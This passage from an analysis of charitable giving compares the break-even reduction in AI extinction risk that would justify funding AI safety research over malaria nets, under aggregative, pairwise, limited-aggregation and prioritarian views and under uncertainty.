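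At 5,000 dollars per death, the first three figures in the last column would be about 0.002, 0.005 and 0.012. The Competing Claims View gives only a lower limit there, because it implies that the children's claims get extra weight but doesn't specify how much.

In the first and last columns, priority raises the break-even by a factor of about two ex ante and six ex post. Moving from the first column to the last lowers the break-even by a factor of about 34, or 41 at the higher cost per death. This second factor is the ratio of the number of people the research protects to the number the nets protect. If each net lowers one child's risk by 1 in 1,000, a billion dollars has to protect 243 million children to avert 243,000 deaths. The research protects 8.2 billion people, 34 times as many, and someone who compares one person with one other ignores that difference.

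Counting the child's own gain reduces the contrast. Adding up then lowers the break-even by a factor of about 18 with no priority, nine with ex ante priority and only three with ex post priority. But two other considerations increase the contrast again.

The first is how much a real net reduces a child's risk of death. In GiveWell's worked example for another net campaign, 1.25 million children under five have effective protection for 1.2 years. Malaria would otherwise kill 0.8% of them each year, and nets cut that by 56%. The campaign averts about 6,600 deaths, so each child's risk falls by roughly 5 in 1,000, about five times the stipulated figure. This raises the break-even between the strongest claims from 0.05 to about 0.26 points. It doesn't change the last column, which depends only on deaths averted per dollar.

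The second is the size of the donation. A million dollars buys a thousandth as many nets as a billion, so the break-even is a thousand times lower for someone who adds up benefits. It stays the same for someone who compares claims one at a time. On that view, a donor with only enough money for one net could fund the research only if her donation lowered everyone's AI risk by about 0.05 points. So pairwise comparison favours aid for practically every ordinary donor, while a large foundation might just reach the break-even. This is odd, since a million small donors acting together can do whatever a foundation can.

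### Where limited aggregation draws the line

Limited aggregation yields a number only after someone decides how weak a claim can be and still count. Suppose the donor discounts claims for probability before comparing them and gives no priority to the worse off. If a claim must be at least half as strong as the child's, the AI risk must fall by 0.03 points before the rich adult's claim counts. If a tenth as strong is enough, the risk must fall by 0.008 points. If a thirty-third is enough, the test makes no difference, and the break-even is 0.0026 points, the same as for someone who adds up all claims.

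The literature does little to narrow this range. Rethink Priorities' verdicts are consistent with a cut-off anywhere between near-equality and a fifty-fold difference. They suggest that contractualist donors maximise the relevant claims they satisfy per dollar, weighted by strength, but applying that rule requires the same cut-off. Mann (2026), who develops and defends limited aggregation, requires only that claims be "sufficiently close in strength".

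Wherever the cut-off is set, the verdict changes abruptly when the AI claims cross it. With a cut-off of a tenth, the rich adults' claims get no weight if the risk falls by just under 0.008 points, but they outweigh the nets about three to one if it falls by just over that.

*On Limited Aggregation* identifies a further ambiguity, which it calls the anchoring problem. To count, a claim might have to be close in strength to the strongest claim in the whole choice, or only to the strongest claim on the opposing side. The two readings agree when all the claims on each side are equally strong, as in most of the examples philosophers use. When each side mixes strong and weak claims, the second reading can count one person's claim to avoid a mild impairment while ignoring an identical claim on the other side.

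Both readings have a strange result for a donor with a mixed aid budget. Suppose the budget pays for the nets and also for an operation on one child who will certainly die without it. If the research would lower AI risk by 0.01 points, each rich adult's claim is less than one eight-thousandth as strong as that child's, so it doesn't count on either reading. With a cut-off of a tenth, the same claims would have counted against the nets alone, and outweighed them. Adding one operation to the budget would therefore change how the donor should spend a billion dollars, unless the donor treated the operation as a separate decision.

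### Stronger priority and a different zero point

The factor of two to six assumes that γ is 1. The next table varies γ for someone who adds up the benefits of a billion dollars. The last column uses the earlier imagined world, in which 5% of people are like the poor child and 5% are like the poor adult, instead of assuming that everyone is like the rich adult.

| γ | Ex ante | Ex post | Ex post, with one person in ten extremely poor |
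|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 |
| 1 | 0.0057 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.21 | 0.046 |

When γ is 2 and everyone is treated as rich, ex post priority raises the break-even about eighty-fold, a larger effect than the choice between adding up and pairwise comparison has. But that result depends on ignoring the poor people whom the research would protect. In the last column, which includes them, the break-even cannot rise above about 0.06 points, however strong the priority. This is because the imagined world contains 410 million poor children, whose claims to lower AI risk get the same weight as the claims of the children who need nets. Past a certain point, stronger priority only makes everyone else's claims negligible on both sides of the comparison.

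The effect of changing the zero point for consumption varies more between views. Raising it from 7 cents to 1 dollar a day roughly halves what the poor child would lose by dying. With no priority, this lowers the break-even for a billion dollars of nets from 0.0026 to about 0.0012 points. With logarithmic priority, the break-even stays the same because the smaller loss and the larger weight cancel, as they do for the poor adult. If γ is above 1, the weight rises by more than enough to offset the smaller loss, so the break-even goes up.

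A higher zero point strengthens the case for the transfer on every view, because the same increase in consumption is a bigger improvement for someone closer to zero. The stipulated improvement corresponds to an increase of about 45%. Leaving aside the recipient's own gain from the research, the break-even against the rich adult's claim rises from 1.4 to 2.3 points with no priority, and from 2.2 to 7.4 points with ex post priority.

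### Doubt about what the money achieves

GiveWell's best guess is that the Congo grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates runs from about 5 to 21 times. If the uncertainty applies equally to deaths averted, the break-even with no priority to the worse off could range from 0.0009 to 0.0034 points. A billion dollars would also probably achieve less per dollar than this grant. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* reports that it directed 427 million dollars in total that year, so a donor spending a billion on nets alone might have to fund places with less malaria. The disease kills an estimated 0.88% of young children each year in the Congo, compared with 0.25% in Zambia.

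Estimates for AI safety research vary far more. In Jones's baseline case, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of American GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1% of that GDP at more than 310 billion dollars, so a billion dollars would lower the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points. Even so small a reduction can justify heavy spending by Americans on their own safety.

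*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), an essay written some years before its publication, gives a much more optimistic range. It assumes that the AI safety field has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 points, and divides the field's cost by that reduction. The result is 1.8 million to 1.25 billion dollars per 0.01 points, with a median of about 27 million. The essay also reports the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, in which 8 to 20 billion dollars lowers existential risk by 0.6 points. It converts this to 1.6 to 4 million dollars per 0.01 points, but dividing the totals gives 133 to 333 million.

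| Assumption about research | Fall in risk for a billion dollars, in points |
|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.00001 |
| NunoSempere, highest cost | 0.008 |
| Rethink Priorities, default settings | 0.03 to 0.075 |
| NunoSempere, median cost | 0.37 |

At the lowest cost in NunoSempere's range, a billion dollars would lower the risk by more than 5 points. That is more than he thinks the whole field has achieved, so the calculation cannot simply be scaled up. Existential risk also includes disasters that leave people alive. All of these figures are assumptions or judgements, and they differ by a factor of more than 30,000. On Jones's baseline, buying nets is the better choice on every view, while at NunoSempere's median, funding research is the better choice on every view in the main table. So a donor's beliefs about the research will often matter more than her choice between moral views.

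Someone who adds up benefits can handle such doubt by using the expected fall in risk. If a billion dollars has a one-in-ten chance of lowering the risk by 0.05 points and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected fall is 0.005 points. That is enough to justify funding the research if the worse off get no priority, but not under either logarithmic version, so priority to the worse off decides the choice in this range.

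She should also include the chance that the research does harm. NunoSempere worries that the AI safety field may have made things worse by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, and notes that people connected with the rationality community, which overlaps with that field, helped create several leading AI companies. If research had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be a fifth as large as if it were certain to help.

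### Dividing a budget between the views

A donor often doesn't need to decide which view is right. With the stipulated net and a γ of at most 1, the views in the main table all favour aid if a billion dollars of research lowers the risk by less than 0.0026 points, and all favour research if it lowers the risk by more than 0.05 points. She has to choose between the views only if her estimate falls between those two figures.

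Dividing her money in proportion to her confidence in each view is easy, but it ignores how much better one option is than the other under each view. A view on which research is slightly better than nets would have as much influence as an equally likely view on which nets are ten times better.

She could instead multiply each option's value on each view by her confidence in that view and add up the results. This takes the stakes into account but needs a common scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the answer. Suppose she expects a billion dollars to lower AI risk by 0.005 points, is equally confident in no priority and in ex post priority with a logarithm, and adds up benefits on both views. The research is worth about 1.9 times as much as the nets on the first view and about a third as much on the second.

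If saving the poor child counts equally on both views, the research is worth 1.13 times as much as the nets on average, so she should fund the research. If saving the rich adult counts equally on both, the nets are worth 1.75 times as much as the research on average, so she should fund the nets. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations. Each view gives the relative value of the two lives, but neither determines how its units compare with the other's.

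Pairwise comparison is even harder to include. If she moves half of her budget from nets to research, someone who adds up benefits will count half the loss of moving all of it. But each child who goes without a net has as strong a claim as if nobody had received one, so splitting the budget makes the decision no easier to justify to that child.

Diminishing returns are a better reason to divide the money, and they apply even to a donor who is certain of one view. The first hundred million dollars of AI safety research may do much more good than the tenth hundred million, and extra nets may do much less good once the places with the most malaria have them. If so, a donor who adds up benefits should fund both until an extra dollar does equal good in either, giving more to nets if she gives more priority to the worse off. To work out the shares, she would need to know how quickly the returns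 to each fall, but even the average return to AI safety research is largely guesswork.
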